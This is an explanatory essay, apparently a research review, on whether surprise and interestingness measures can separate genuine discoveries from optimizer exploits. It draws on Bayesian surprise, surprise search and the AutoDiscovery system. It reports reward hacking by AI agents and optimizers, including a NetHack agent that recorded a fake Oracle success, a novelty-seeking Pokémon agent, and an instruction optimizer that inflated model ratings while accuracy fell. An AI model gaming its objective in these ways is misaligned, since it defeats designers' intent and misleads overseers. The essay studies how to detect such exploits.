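For a continuous range of hypotheses, an integral replaces the sum. Surprise is zero if the data don't change the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi's unit of surprise, the "wow", corresponds to a doubling of belief in a single hypothesis.

Consider an observer who doubts that an agent can reach the Oracle in NetHack. The unknown quantity is the agent's success rate. A convenient way to express beliefs about a rate is the Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* act roughly like counts of successes and failures that the observer already has in mind. This observer holds Beta(2, 10), which puts the expected success rate at 2/12, or 17%. Then the game records ten successes in ten attempts. Each success adds one to *a*, so the belief becomes Beta(12, 10), with an expected rate of 55%. The Bayesian surprise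 is

ln [B(2, 10) / B(12, 10)] + 10 [ψ(12) − ψ(22)] ≈ 10.38 − 6.25 ≈ 4.12 nats,

where B is the beta function and ψ the digamma function, both of which standard software can compute. (The last digit reflects rounding.) This is a large change of mind, equal to about 5.9 wows.

The calculation uses ten recorded successes and no other fact about the games. It gives 4.12 nats whether the Oracle was real or hallucinated.

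Itti and Baldi describe a related case, in which an observation is very improbable under a hypothesis and equally improbable under its only rival. The observation is an extreme outlier, but it carries little Bayesian surprise because it does not help the observer choose between the two. Similarly, someone might wonder whether the successful agent travelled to the Oracle or tricked the test. If both explanations predict a recorded success equally well, seeing that success does not change the odds between them. The dungeon level would change those odds, because the explanations make different predictions about it.

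The definition also has two versions. Itti and Baldi weight the logarithms by the posterior, as above. Baldi's earlier paper weighted them by the prior, which reverses the direction of the divergence. For the Oracle observer, this gives 9.82 nats instead of 4.12. Bayesian surprise scores from two systems are comparable only if both use the same direction.

Itti and Baldi tested whether their measure predicts what people look at by recording 10,192 eye movements from eight people watching video clips. A program calculated the Bayesian surprise of each patch of the screen from simple features such as colour and motion. People looked at places more surprising than average in 72% of the eye movements, and in 84% of those where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place. Bayesian surprise also predicted gaze better than five other measures, and nearly 20% better than the best of them.

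*Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* reports a different outcome for hearing. When listeners rated how unpredictable whole sequences sounded, an approximate form of surprisal predicted their ratings well and Bayesian surprise did much worse, even though the two measures had picked out nearly the same moments within each sequence. This result does not directly contradict the eye-tracking result, because the eye-tracking study measured responses moment by moment rather than over a whole sequence. The eye-tracking result is more relevant to flagging items for reviewers, since a flag has to draw attention to one item among many. But it shows only that people look at surprising things, and people look at accidents as readily as inventions.

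### The noise problem

An untuned television shows "snow", a pattern of random black and white dots. Baldi points out that snow is the most boring programme yet has the highest surprisal.

For example, when a television with a screen of 100 by 100 pixels has no signal, each pixel is black or white at random. Any particular pattern of this snow has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>10,000</sup>, or a surprisal of 10,000 bits. A viewer turns on the set 99.9% confident that a programme will appear, which leaves a probability of 0.001 that the signal is missing. The first frame of snow raises that probability to almost 1, so its Bayesian surprise is log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about 10 bits. The second frame shows a completely different pattern, but the viewer already believes that the signal is missing, so its Bayesian surprise is almost zero. Its surprisal is still 10,000 bits, as is that of every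 later frame.

Yanagisawa and Honda (2025), in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, give the equation that connects the two measures:

surprisal = Bayesian surprise + remaining uncertainty

The remaining uncertainty is how improbable the data still are, on average, once the observer has updated. The equation gives 10,010 = 10 + 10,000 for the first frame of snow and, allowing for rounding, 10.38 = 4.12 + 6.25 nats for the ten Oracle successes. Learning removes the first term on the right, but if the source is random, nothing can remove the second.

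This matters for optimizers because their results contain a lot of randomness. The agent in *Pokémon Red* that stood watching flowers and water was earning a novelty reward for something much like television snow. Grace and Maher note in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* that critics of distance-based novelty likewise object that it overvalues noise. Some of those critics would instead reward results that help a learner understand the world, which is the idea behind measures of learnability and compression progress. Bayesian surprise handles snow well, provided the observer has a hypothesis under which the noise is normal.

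But an optimizer that exploits the same flaw in every run also soon stops surprising an observer who keeps updating, even though the flaw is still there. Baldi shows that in simple cases the surprise of each new observation shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations so far. If the Oracle observer sees ten further successes, the belief moves from Beta(12, 10) to Beta(22, 10), and the Bayesian surprise is only 1.02 nats. Baldi warns that low surprise does not mean the observer has a good model.

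Extreme results can also produce little Bayesian surprise. In the usual Gaussian (bell-shaped) model, surprise grows with the square of the prediction error. Yanagisawa and Honda added a constant background of noise to the model and found that surprise then rises to a peak and falls again as the error grows. An observer who attributes an absurd reading to noise learns little from it. If an optimizer exploited a simulator glitch to make a robot move at an impossible speed, such an observer might dismiss the result as noise.

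### Patterns where there should be none

Bayesian surprise also requires a set of hypotheses, and the observer cannot shift belief towards an explanation outside it. The Oracle observer who considers only different success rates cannot represent a hallucination. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a brick coming through a window, which is surprising because nobody had considered the possibility. The paper quotes Baldi and Itti's admission that nobody had yet precisely formalized how a learner realizes that all its hypotheses are inadequate.

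Maguire and colleagues propose that people feel surprise when they notice a pattern that their model does not account for. They measure it as *randomness deficiency*:

*d*(*x*|*P*) = log [1/*P*(*x*)] − *C*(*x*|*P*)

The first term is the surprisal of *x* under the model *P*. The second is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given access to *P*.

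Suppose a fair coin produces 30 tosses with no obvious order, and then 30 tails in a row. Both sequences have a probability of 1 in 2<sup>30</sup> and a surprisal of 30 bits. The disorderly one has no description shorter than itself, so its deficiency is about zero. The run of tails has a very short description. Maguire and colleagues write the run as zeros and use the 18-character phrase "Print thirty zeros" as a stand-in for the shortest program, which gives a deficiency of 30 − 18 = 12.

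Randomness deficiency also handles television snow. Once the model predicts snow, each frame has a surprisal of 10,000 bits and takes 10,000 bits to write out, so the deficiency is zero. When the snow begins, the model is still predicting a programme, so the first frame of snow has a surprisal much greater than 10,000 bits. That frame still takes only 10,000 bits to write out, so its deficiency is large.

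No program can calculate the shortest description in general, so anyone who uses the measure has to approximate it with a compressor, which finds only some patterns. Maguire and colleagues built a compressor for lottery tickets that encodes the gaps between the six numbers, using shorter codes for smaller gaps. They bought two real tickets with random numbers and mixed each with four invented sequences that their compressor could shorten more. They asked 130 students to rank the five sequences in each set by how likely each was to be the real ticket. The first ticket was correctly picked by 64% of the students and the second by 66%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

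The students treated patterns as evidence that a sequence had not come from a random draw. They were right in this experiment, but the researchers had made the real ticket the least patterned in each set of five. The result supports the claim that people notice such patterns, but it is weaker evidence of how often a pattern in real data has an interesting cause.

Maguire and colleagues distinguish surprise *detection*, the first sense that something is off, from surprise *calculation*, the assessment of how much one's beliefs have changed. A cloud shaped like a dog scores high on detection, but most people decide it is a fluke and change no beliefs. A reviewer's flag has to work more like detection, because it comes before anyone has an explanation.

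The measure might well have caught the "Enter" trick. Suppose a model assigned equal probability to each of 32 keys a NetHack agent could press. Twenty presses of "Enter" in a row would have a surprisal of 100 bits and a very short description, so the deficiency would be high. It would be about as high for an agent that walked down a long corridor by pressing one direction key 20 times. A better model of play would assign a higher probability to walking down corridors, so the result again depends on where the expectations come from.

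### Novelty, surprise and transformation as unexpectedness

Grace and Maher try to put several of these ideas into one vocabulary. They define unexpectedness as how far an artefact violates an observer's confident predictions, and they describe three well-known notions in terms of it:

- **Novelty** is unexpectedness relative to the prediction that the field will carry on as it has in the past.
- **Surprise** is the observer's emotional response to something unexpected.
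- **Transformation**, Boden's term for creativity that changes what a field considers possible, is surprise measured by how much the artefact changed knowledge of the field.

The last is close to Bayesian surprise, and Grace and Maher cite Baldi and Itti's work as the link between measuring surprise by improbability and by its effect on knowledge. They regard each of the three as a sign of creativity only when the result also has value, and they describe a result that is only novel as merely weird.

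Their definition includes confidence to separate unexpectedness from ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about NetHack has no firm prediction for a success to violate. The table below shows the effect of confidence in the Oracle calculation, with scores in nats for ten successes in a row under four starting beliefs.

| Observer | Starting belief | Expected success rate | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
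|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubter | Beta(2, 10) | 17% | 10.38 | 4.12 |
| Firm doubter | Beta(20, 100) | 17% | 16.32 | 1.53 |
| Mild doubter after ten earlier successes | Beta(12, 10) | 55% | 4.83 | 1.02 |
| Optimist | Beta(10, 2) | 83% | 1.34 | 0.36 |

The two doubters expect the same success rate, but the firm one has in effect ten times as much evidence for it. The ten successes are therefore less probable for the firm doubter, and on Grace and Maher's definition they are more unexpected. Yet they move the firm doubter's beliefs much less, so the Bayesian surprise is lower. A program that ranks results by surprisal would give more attention to the upset of a well-supported belief, and one that ranks by Bayesian surprise would give more to the upset of a tentative one. For catching exploits I would expect surprisal to have the advantage here, because

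 a success that contradicts a hundred earlier failures deserves a look even if it barely shifts the observer's estimate.

### Predicting the next car

Maher and colleagues built an expectation model from a database of 572 cars made between 1878 and 2009, with up to nine mechanical measurements for each, such as weight, engine size and top speed. They fitted a straight line to each measurement over time. A car's surprise was its distance from the line's value for the year it was made.

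Maher and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the line. A line through all the cars picked out clear outliers, such as the top speed of the 1964 Ferrari 250LM. But because it included later cars, it could not identify trendsetters, which look less unusual once other cars have followed them. A line through only the earlier cars found mostly the same outliers, though the results differed for top speed and one other measurement. With this method, a few extreme early cars skewed the expectations for every later one. The third method used only the previous ten years, and they found that the length of this window strongly influenced the results. They liked this sensitivity, because people of different ages may also be surprised by different cars. They had not yet compared any of the scores with human judgments.

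The same method would work on an optimizer, with training time in place of calendar time, but it would miss exploits that follow the trend. In the StarCraft II experiments, for example, rewards rose steadily, so a line fitted to them would have revealed nothing odd. Maher and colleagues also checked one measurement at a time, which misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. In NetHack, staying on the first level is ordinary and a recorded success is at least hoped for, but the two together are bizarre.

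### Four sources of expectations

**The designer.** Suppose the designer of the Oracle task believes that one game in five gets past the first level, that one in ten of those reaches the Oracle, and that a game that stays on the first level has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being recorded as a success. A recorded success then has a probability of about 0.02 and a surprisal of 5.6 bits. A success by an agent that never left the first level has a probability of 0.8 × 0.0001, or 13.6 bits. The extra 8 bits come from the designer's knowledge that the Oracle is several levels down, which is part of the task's purpose. The higher score still shows only that an assumption was wrong. If NetHack had a legitimate way to summon the Oracle to the first level, an agent that discovered it would also score 13.6 bits.

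Designers don't always apply what they know. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known experiment in which people counting passes in a basketball video failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume. A designer who watches only the success rate may likewise overlook the dungeon level.

**A domain expert** may find one part of a behaviour less surprising than a beginner would, and another part more surprising. An experienced NetHack player already knows that yellow molds are hallucinogenic, but the reader whose objection led to the "Enter" trick was surprised by how long a beginner's character had survived. Expertise can also mislead, as it did with Move 37.

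**A model trained on past runs** is easy to build and needs no expert, but it learns to expect whatever the optimizer usually does. Before the exploit appeared, success on the Oracle task was very rare. Once about 30% of games ended in success, a model trained on those games would give each success a surprisal of only 1.7 bits. A model trained before the exploit and not updated would keep giving the exploit high scores, but it would also keep flagging every legitimate improvement made since then.

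Language models can supply probabilities for results with no earlier record. Researchers who study reading already use statistical language models to calculate a word's surprisal from its probability in context, and Zarcone and colleagues report that surprisal correlates with how long people take to read the word. A program could similarly describe a task to a language model and ask how likely a certain result is. AutoDiscovery, an automated research system, calculates Bayesian surprise from a language model's beliefs before and after the model is given evidence.

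The answer would depend on the model's training text, including any accounts of earlier exploits such as the CoastRunners boat. It would also depend on how the result was worded, because "The agent stood beside the Oracle" describes a success, while a full account of the corpse and the key presses describes something very strange. In a similar example from Zarcone and colleagues, a television viewer who knows no English understands neither CNN nor the BBC, so which one appears makes little difference to the viewer's beliefs. Likewise, a model that receives only the word "success" has little basis for distinguishing the two kinds of Oracle.

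### Searching for surprise

Gravina and colleagues used an expectation model to steer an optimizer. Their method, *surprise search*, predicts where a population of robots is heading and rewards robots that end up elsewhere:

1. It groups the robots' stopping points in each of the last two generations into *k* clusters and finds the centre of each cluster.
2. It pairs each centre with the centre of the same cluster one generation earlier.
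3. It extends the line between the two by one step, which gives a predicted point for the new generation.
4. It scores each new robot by its average distance from the *n* nearest predicted points.

In symbols, the score of robot *i* is

*s*(*i*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>j=1…n</sub> *d*(*i*, *p*<sub>i,j</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i,j</sub> is the *j*-th nearest predicted point. The formula is the same as the one for novelty, except that predicted points replace actual robots.

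Suppose a single cluster's centre moves from (10, 20) to (14, 26), so its predicted next position is (18, 32). A robot that stops at (18, 35) scores 3, even if no robot has been there before. A robot that returns to (10, 20) scores 14.4, because the population was predicted to move away from that spot. Novelty search would give the returning robot little credit if its archive held robots from the same place.

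The mazes are *deceptive*, meaning that the obvious score steers the search away from a solution. Ordinary "objective" search rewards a robot for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring walls. In the hard maze, its robots soon settled in a dead end near the goal and stopped improving. They scored well on the implemented objective without solving the maze, so they are a mild form of exploit.

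The first test, by Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis in *Surprise Search*, ended almost level. In the hard maze, surprise search succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and novelty search in 48. The 2017 paper added more difficult mazes and used 100 runs of each method:

| Maze | Runs solved by surprise search | Runs solved by novelty search | Average evaluations, surprise search | Average evaluations, novelty search |
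|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 99 | 93 | 23,566 | 28,493 |
| Very hard | 99 | 85 | 76,261 | 115,600 |
| Extremely hard | 67 | 48 | 154,794 | 178,045 |

Objective search never solved either of the two hardest mazes, and a version of surprise search with random predictions never solved the extremely hard one. Another version, which made no predictions and measured distance from the current clusters, solved the very hard maze 88 times and the extremely hard one 39 times, much like novelty search. Surprise search's advantage therefore seems to come from its predictions.

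Some of that advantage may come from tuning, since Gravina and colleagues tried about 24 combinations of settings per maze for surprise search and six for novelty search. They also ran both methods with fixed settings on 60 randomly generated mazes, which is a fairer comparison. Surprise search had more successes than novelty search in 40% of those mazes and fewer in 8%, and the two tied in the rest. Gravina and colleagues suspect that being able to revisit old areas with a different controller helps surprise search, but say they lack evidence for why the method works.

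Later work put quality back into the search. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) combines surprise with *local competition*, which compares each candidate's quality only with that of similar candidates. Two versions of the method also use novelty. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), combining surprise, novelty and local competition was more efficient and robust than novelty search on 60 highly deceptive mazes.

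These experiments show that rewarding surprise can help an optimizer escape a misleading objective, but the surprise score did not identify which robots had solved the maze. A robot could earn a high score by stopping in an unexpected dead end, and if the simulator had let robots slip through walls, surprise search would have rewarded the first ones to do it. Gravina and colleagues identified the successful robots by separately checking whether each one had come within five units of the goal.

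## Has Bayesian surprise found real discoveries?

Surprise search rewarded robots for stopping in unexpected places. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to research. The system is given a dataset but no research question. It proposes hypotheses, tests them by writing and running statistical code, and returns to the areas where results most often contradict a language model's predictions. The surprise score flagged at least one finding that has since held up in new data and in laboratory tissue, but it took that separate evidence to show the finding was real.

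### Counting changes of belief

The expectations come from a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments. Before an experiment, AutoDiscovery asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. Other agents built on the same model then write the code, run it and review the output. AutoDiscovery shows the model the results and asks 30 more times. If *k*<sub>prior</sub> and *k*<sub>post</sub> are the numbers of "true" answers in the two rounds, the beliefs are

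prior = Beta(1 + *k*<sub>prior</sub>, 31 − *k*<sub>prior</sub>)

posterior = Beta(1 + *k*<sub>prior</sub> + *k*<sub>post</sub>, 61 − *k*<sub>prior</sub> − *k*<sub>post</sub>)

Bayesian surprise is the divergence between them, as in the Oracle calculation. AutoDiscovery adds a further rule: a result counts as a surprise only if the average belief crosses 0.5, so that the model goes from leaning towards "true" to leaning towards "false", or the reverse. The search then earns one point per surprise, whatever its size. Three invented cases show the effect:

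| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Divergence (nats) | Counts as a surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 7.6 | Yes |
| 24 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.0 | No |
| 16 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.24 | Yes |

In the second case a large change in belief earns nothing, and in the third a tiny change earns a full point. In February 2026 the team replaced the all-or-nothing point with a reward that grows with the size of the change, because many hypotheses were close to the threshold. They also replaced the divergence with the change in average belief, so the current system no longer rewards Bayesian surprise in the strict sense.

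The team did keep the explicit updating, which combines the two rounds of answers by formula, after a test with the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan". GPT-4o's average belief began at 0.96. When the team gave it 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts, its stated belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. The formula gave 0.74. A language model's stated new belief may therefore exaggerate how much the evidence should have changed it.

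### A search that rewards surprise

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one, and the model reads the results along that branch before proposing it. To choose which branch to extend, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Each hypothesis *H* gets the score

UCT(*H*) = (surprises at *H* and below) / *N*(*H*) + *C* √(2 log *N*(parent) / *N*(*H*))

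where *N* counts visits and *C* sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the search has barely tried. Suppose *C* is 1 and the parent has had 12 visits. A branch with six surprises in ten visits scores 1.30, while a branch with one surprise in two visits scores 2.08, so the search tries the less explored branch.

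Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets, on subjects including freshwater fish, mortgage lending and brain tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. The tree search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies, and did best on 17 of the 21. When they switched the language model to o4-mini, a simpler search that always extended the highest-scoring branch did as well as the tree search. Like Divago's perfect scores, these comparisons measure only how well the search raised its implemented objective.

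### Did the findings surprise people?

To compare the surprise score with human opinion, the team also ran the search with three other rewards. For these rewards, they asked the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Human annotators then rated 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, with three annotators for each hypothesis.

| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
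|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's direct rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The very large gap in the first column shows that a model's measured change of belief was a far better guide to human surprise than its own judgment of what is surprising. The other two columns are almost flat, so people did not find the more surprising hypotheses any more interesting or useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The flat columns could also mean that Bayesian surprise selected only for surprise.

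The paper calls its annotators domain experts, which overstates their expertise. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences, but many of the 21 datasets concern economics or human behaviour. Annotators typically spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Agreement among them (where 1 is perfect) was 0.71 for those who knew the subject well, 0.51 for those with medium familiarity and 0.61 for those with little. The surprise rate hardly depended on familiarity.

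In the survey, people said how far they believed each hypothesis, but not whether the result surprised them. The team presumably inferred surprise by comparing those beliefs with AutoDiscovery's results. If so, a faulty analysis would also register as human surprise, because an annotator who correctly believed in an effect would be counted as surprised when the analysis missed it. The 67% figure is good evidence that people and the model share expectations, but it can't show that the findings were correct.

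### Checking the experiments

Agarwal and colleagues checked validity separately, by having team members examine 175 experiments from one run on one dataset, which covers body weight, income and saving. The reviewers judged 98.6% of the experiments valid and 98.0% faithfully implemented. The surprise score played no part in these judgments.

"Valid" here meant that the available data allowed the experiment and that the experiment would help test the hypothesis. Both checks could miss a flaw in the data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which describes another automated research system, warns that a statistically significant hypothesis may depend on artefacts in its dataset or restate something well known.

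More of AutoDiscovery's surprises went from "supported" to "unsupported" than the other way, which means an expected effect often failed to appear. These surprises need particular care because a weak test can miss a real effect. In one of the paper's sample outputs, a regression on 80 brain donors tests for an interaction between years of education and Alzheimer's stage, and finds none (*p* = 0.98). The software adds a warning about possible strong multicollinearity, meaning the predictors may overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects. If a model had rated the interaction as likely beforehand, this output would count as a surprise whether the interaction was absent or the test just couldn't detect it.

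The most thorough check of an AutoDiscovery finding comes from cancer research. Scientists at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where much of the AutoDiscovery team works, and the hospital group Providence Swedish ran the system on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public dataset of more than 30 cancer types. According to GeekWire, the system flagged signs that invasive lobular carcinoma, which makes up about 15% of breast cancer diagnoses in the United States, may respond better to immunotherapy than researchers had thought. Ai2 says the disease had been considered "immune cold", or unresponsive to such treatment. The Providence Swedish team found the same pattern in a second set of patients and then in tumour tissue.

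This is a good candidate for a discovery in the full sense, since it was unexpected and passed independent checks. The researchers caution that it doesn't prove immunotherapy would work. We also can't estimate the system's success rate from a single success. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* treats the system's results as promising leads that make expert judgment and rigorous validation more important.

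### When earlier findings change the expectations

AutoDiscovery obtained each prior without taking into account earlier findings from the same run. If it had just found that wealthier people save more in one region, a similar result in the next region could still count as surprising.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up, measured how often this happens. The model received the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before giving its prior. A hypothesis counted as a surprise if the average belief then moved by at least 0.3. Across five datasets, runs of 200 hypotheses averaged 85.1 surprises with the old fixed priors. Updating the priors removed 53.5% of these but added new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, because earlier findings had led the model to expect the wrong result. The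 net drop was 31.8 surprises, or about 37%.

The team also showed neuroscientists and social scientists hypotheses from their own fields, together with related earlier results. The experts judged the earlier results informative about 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had flagged as surprising (29.5%) and 8 of the 32 in social science (25%). The paper's introduction describes these hypotheses as "substantially implied" by earlier discoveries, which is a stronger claim than the experts seem to have endorsed. The details of the expert study are hard to assess because the appendix that should describe it contains only "TBA".

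Knowing that many surprises were repeats did not by itself improve the search. When the team rewarded only surprises that survived the updated priors, the system explored different hypotheses but found almost the same number of lasting surprises. Part of the trouble was that, once it had chosen a branch, it picked the next hypothesis at random from a prepared list. Three changes to that step helped:

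- It discarded candidates if earlier results had already shifted the model's belief in them by more than 0.2.
- It preferred candidates unlike anything it had tested.
- It removed near-duplicates during the run instead of afterwards.

Together, these changes and the new reward produced about 41 more lasting surprises per run of 500 hypotheses than the original search did, a gain of 30.6%. Roughly half of that gain seems to come from removing duplicates, because it fell to 13.4% when the original search removed them too.

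Updated priors make surprise a better measure of new information. But they would also make a recurring flaw in a dataset less surprising each time, just as the repeated Oracle successes became less surprising. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when evidence is stronger or conflicting.

### Surprise and scientific impact

One reason the AutoDiscovery team chose surprise was a study of existing science. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They built a model that uses one year's papers to predict which combinations of keywords will appear in the next. The expected frequency of a combination *h* is

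λ<sub>h</sub> = Σ<sub>d</sub> Π<sub>i∈h</sub> θ<sub>id</sub> × Π<sub>i∈h</sub> *r*<sub>i</sub>

where θ<sub>id</sub> is how strongly keyword *i* belongs to topic *d*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is how prominent the keyword is. The model therefore expects prominent keywords from the same topic to occur together, and a paper that joins obscure or distant ones is surprising. Shi and Evans did the same for the journals each paper cites, which show the fields it draws on.

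A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as average to be hits, and those with the most surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that ranked highest on both measures were hits.

This is strong evidence that surprise can accompany importance, but every paper in the study had already passed peer review. Shi and Evans expect the link to depend on the scepticism that unusual work faces in peer review. Reviewers had presumably rejected many papers that were surprising because they were wrong. An optimizer's results haven't been filtered this way, so someone checking them can't assume that half of the most surprising ones will matter.

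*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) scored the abstracts of more than two million papers by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. The papers were published after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Papers on lists of the year's breakthroughs had higher perplexity than others, as did papers that a panel of 11 scientists had named as surprising. But the most perplexing papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated work and the most discounted. They also received fewer citations in the short term, and reviewers were less sure about them. In the humanities, by contrast, the least perplexing work was the most celebrated.

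Over-representation at both extremes is consistent with surprise predicting how extreme an outcome will be, but not in which direction. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) found that citations correlate less with surprise than with what it calls prescience, which is whether an unusual combination later becomes routine. Nobody can calculate prescience when a result first appears, so it can't be used to flag new results. Citations are also a more direct measure of attention than of truth.

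### Tests with known answers

Simulations let researchers compare a system's conclusions with the right answer. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed equations for an unknown system, and separate software fitted them to data and calculated how plausible each was. The software then chose the experiment with the greatest *expected information gain*, which is the Bayesian surprise an experiment would produce on average. To learn how a drug slows an enzyme, for example, it would favour an experiment where two rival explanations predict different reaction rates. On four simulated benchmarks, the method predicted new results more accurately than the other systems and recovered the exact equation more often. Bayesian surprise can therefore guide a search towards the truth when the candidate explanations are explicit and the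 measurements are sound, but an exploit is more likely to violate the second condition.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, came closer to testing surprise against error. They asked language models for claims about how design choices affect neural networks, and used two benchmarks whose tables contain the measured results for every design. On the larger benchmark, only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims were true. A panel of other models estimated how likely each claim was, and a set of claims received the score

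*R* = Σ (*T* − π)

where *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's probability after calibration. A true claim that the panel considered 20% likely earns 0.8, while one it considered 90% likely earns 0.1.

One procedure improved this score. Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims, then was instructed to keep ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. *R* rose by 1.77 per set of ten, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. The gain depended on a few recurring claims, and Yang and Shi confirmed it for only one model on one benchmark.

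Yang and Shi let an optimizer revise the instructions to raise another model's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, but those were the kinds most often true. This was an exploit by the definitions used here, and the novelty rating was part of the exploited objective. On one benchmark even *R* rose for two of the three models, so Yang and Shi needed the plain count of true claims to see the damage.

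In the panel's estimates for the larger benchmark, GPT-6 Astra gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one in 91% of pairs, and the weaker Claude Haiku did so in 67%. So before anyone runs a test, the claims most surprising by a strong model's estimates are the most likely to be false.

Yang and Shi used the tables to judge truth and the panel to judge surprise. Neither they nor the AutoDiscovery team tested how well a surprise score separates known exploits from known discoveries. AutoDiscovery would suit such a test. Researchers could plant a flaw in a dataset, such as a miscoded column, and compare the surprise scores of findings that depend on the flaw with those of findings that do not.

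## Do interestingness measures add what surprise lacks?

A surprise score can be as high for a pointless accident as for a breakthrough. Researchers in data mining, automated mathematics and machine learning have tried to do better with *interestingness measures*, scores meant to rank results by how much they deserve attention. These measures add usefulness, learnability and human taste to surprise. They are good at filtering out noise and trivia, but an exploit is often neither. An optimizer rewarded for a high interestingness score can also exploit that score.

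### Scores from data mining

Data-mining software searches databases for patterns, such as "customers who buy A also tend to buy B". McGarry (2005) notes in *A survey of interestingness measures for knowledge discovery* that a search can generate hundreds or thousands of patterns, many of them trivial or already known to the organization, so someone has to filter them.

*Objective* measures do this with the data alone. One of the best known is lift, which compares how often A and B occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

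lift(A → B) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

Suppose a log of 1,000 NetHack games contains 300 recorded Oracle successes and 400 games in which the agent ate a yellow mold, with 290 games having both. The lift of "ate a yellow mold → success" is 0.29 / (0.40 × 0.30) ≈ 2.4, so the two occur together 2.4 times as often as they would by chance. This rule would help a reviewer a great deal, because eating a mold should have nothing to do with finding the Oracle. But if the agent had really travelled down the dungeon, the rule "reached level five → success" could have the same counts and lift. The reviewer can tell the two rules apart only by knowing what the task was for. Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005), in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, make a similar point when they call objective measures mere estimates of a user's interest,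 which is subjective.

*Subjective* measures therefore include facts about the user. In the 1990s, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin proposed two, unexpectedness and actionability. A pattern is unexpected if it contradicts the user's beliefs, and actionable if the user can act on it to their advantage. Actionability doesn't separate exploits from discoveries, because a designer can act on an exploit by fixing the flaw and on a discovery by adopting the idea.

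Their treatment of beliefs is more promising. They distinguish soft beliefs, which evidence can change, from hard beliefs, which it cannot. If data contradict a hard belief, the user should conclude that something is wrong with the data. A designer who entered "the Oracle is never on the first level" as a hard belief would have caught the NetHack exploit. But the designer has to think of the right belief beforehand, and nobody had written down that the tokamak controller must not strain the machine. A mistaken hard belief would also lead the user to reject discoveries. In 2016 many Go players might have entered "a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line", which would have ruled out Move 37.

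Geng and Hamilton's survey of interestingness measures, as summarized in notes from the University of Regina, lists nine criteria for an interesting pattern: conciseness, generality, reliability, peculiarity, diversity, novelty, surprisingness, utility and actionability. An exploit can do well on nearly all of them. It should fail only on utility, and only if the user rates utility by the intended purpose. That rating is the same value judgment that Ritchie's criteria and Simonton's formula depended on.

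### Programs that judged mathematics

A program can generate endless true mathematical statements, but most of them are dull. Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, started with concepts from elementary set theory and made new ones by altering their definitions. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM used some heuristics (rules of thumb) to move towards promising topics and others to rate its finds for utility and "interestingness".

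AM went on to rediscover arithmetic, but its ratings may explain only part of this success. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributes much of it to LISP, the programming language in which AM stored its definitions. LISP can express many common mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small change to one useful idea often produced another. As the definitions grew to half a page, AM's success rate fell.

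Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, rated its concepts by a weighted sum of measures such as novelty and simplicity. It came up with "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 9 is refactorable because it has three divisors and is divisible by 3. HR also passed its conjectures to a separate theorem prover, whose results did not depend on the interestingness score.

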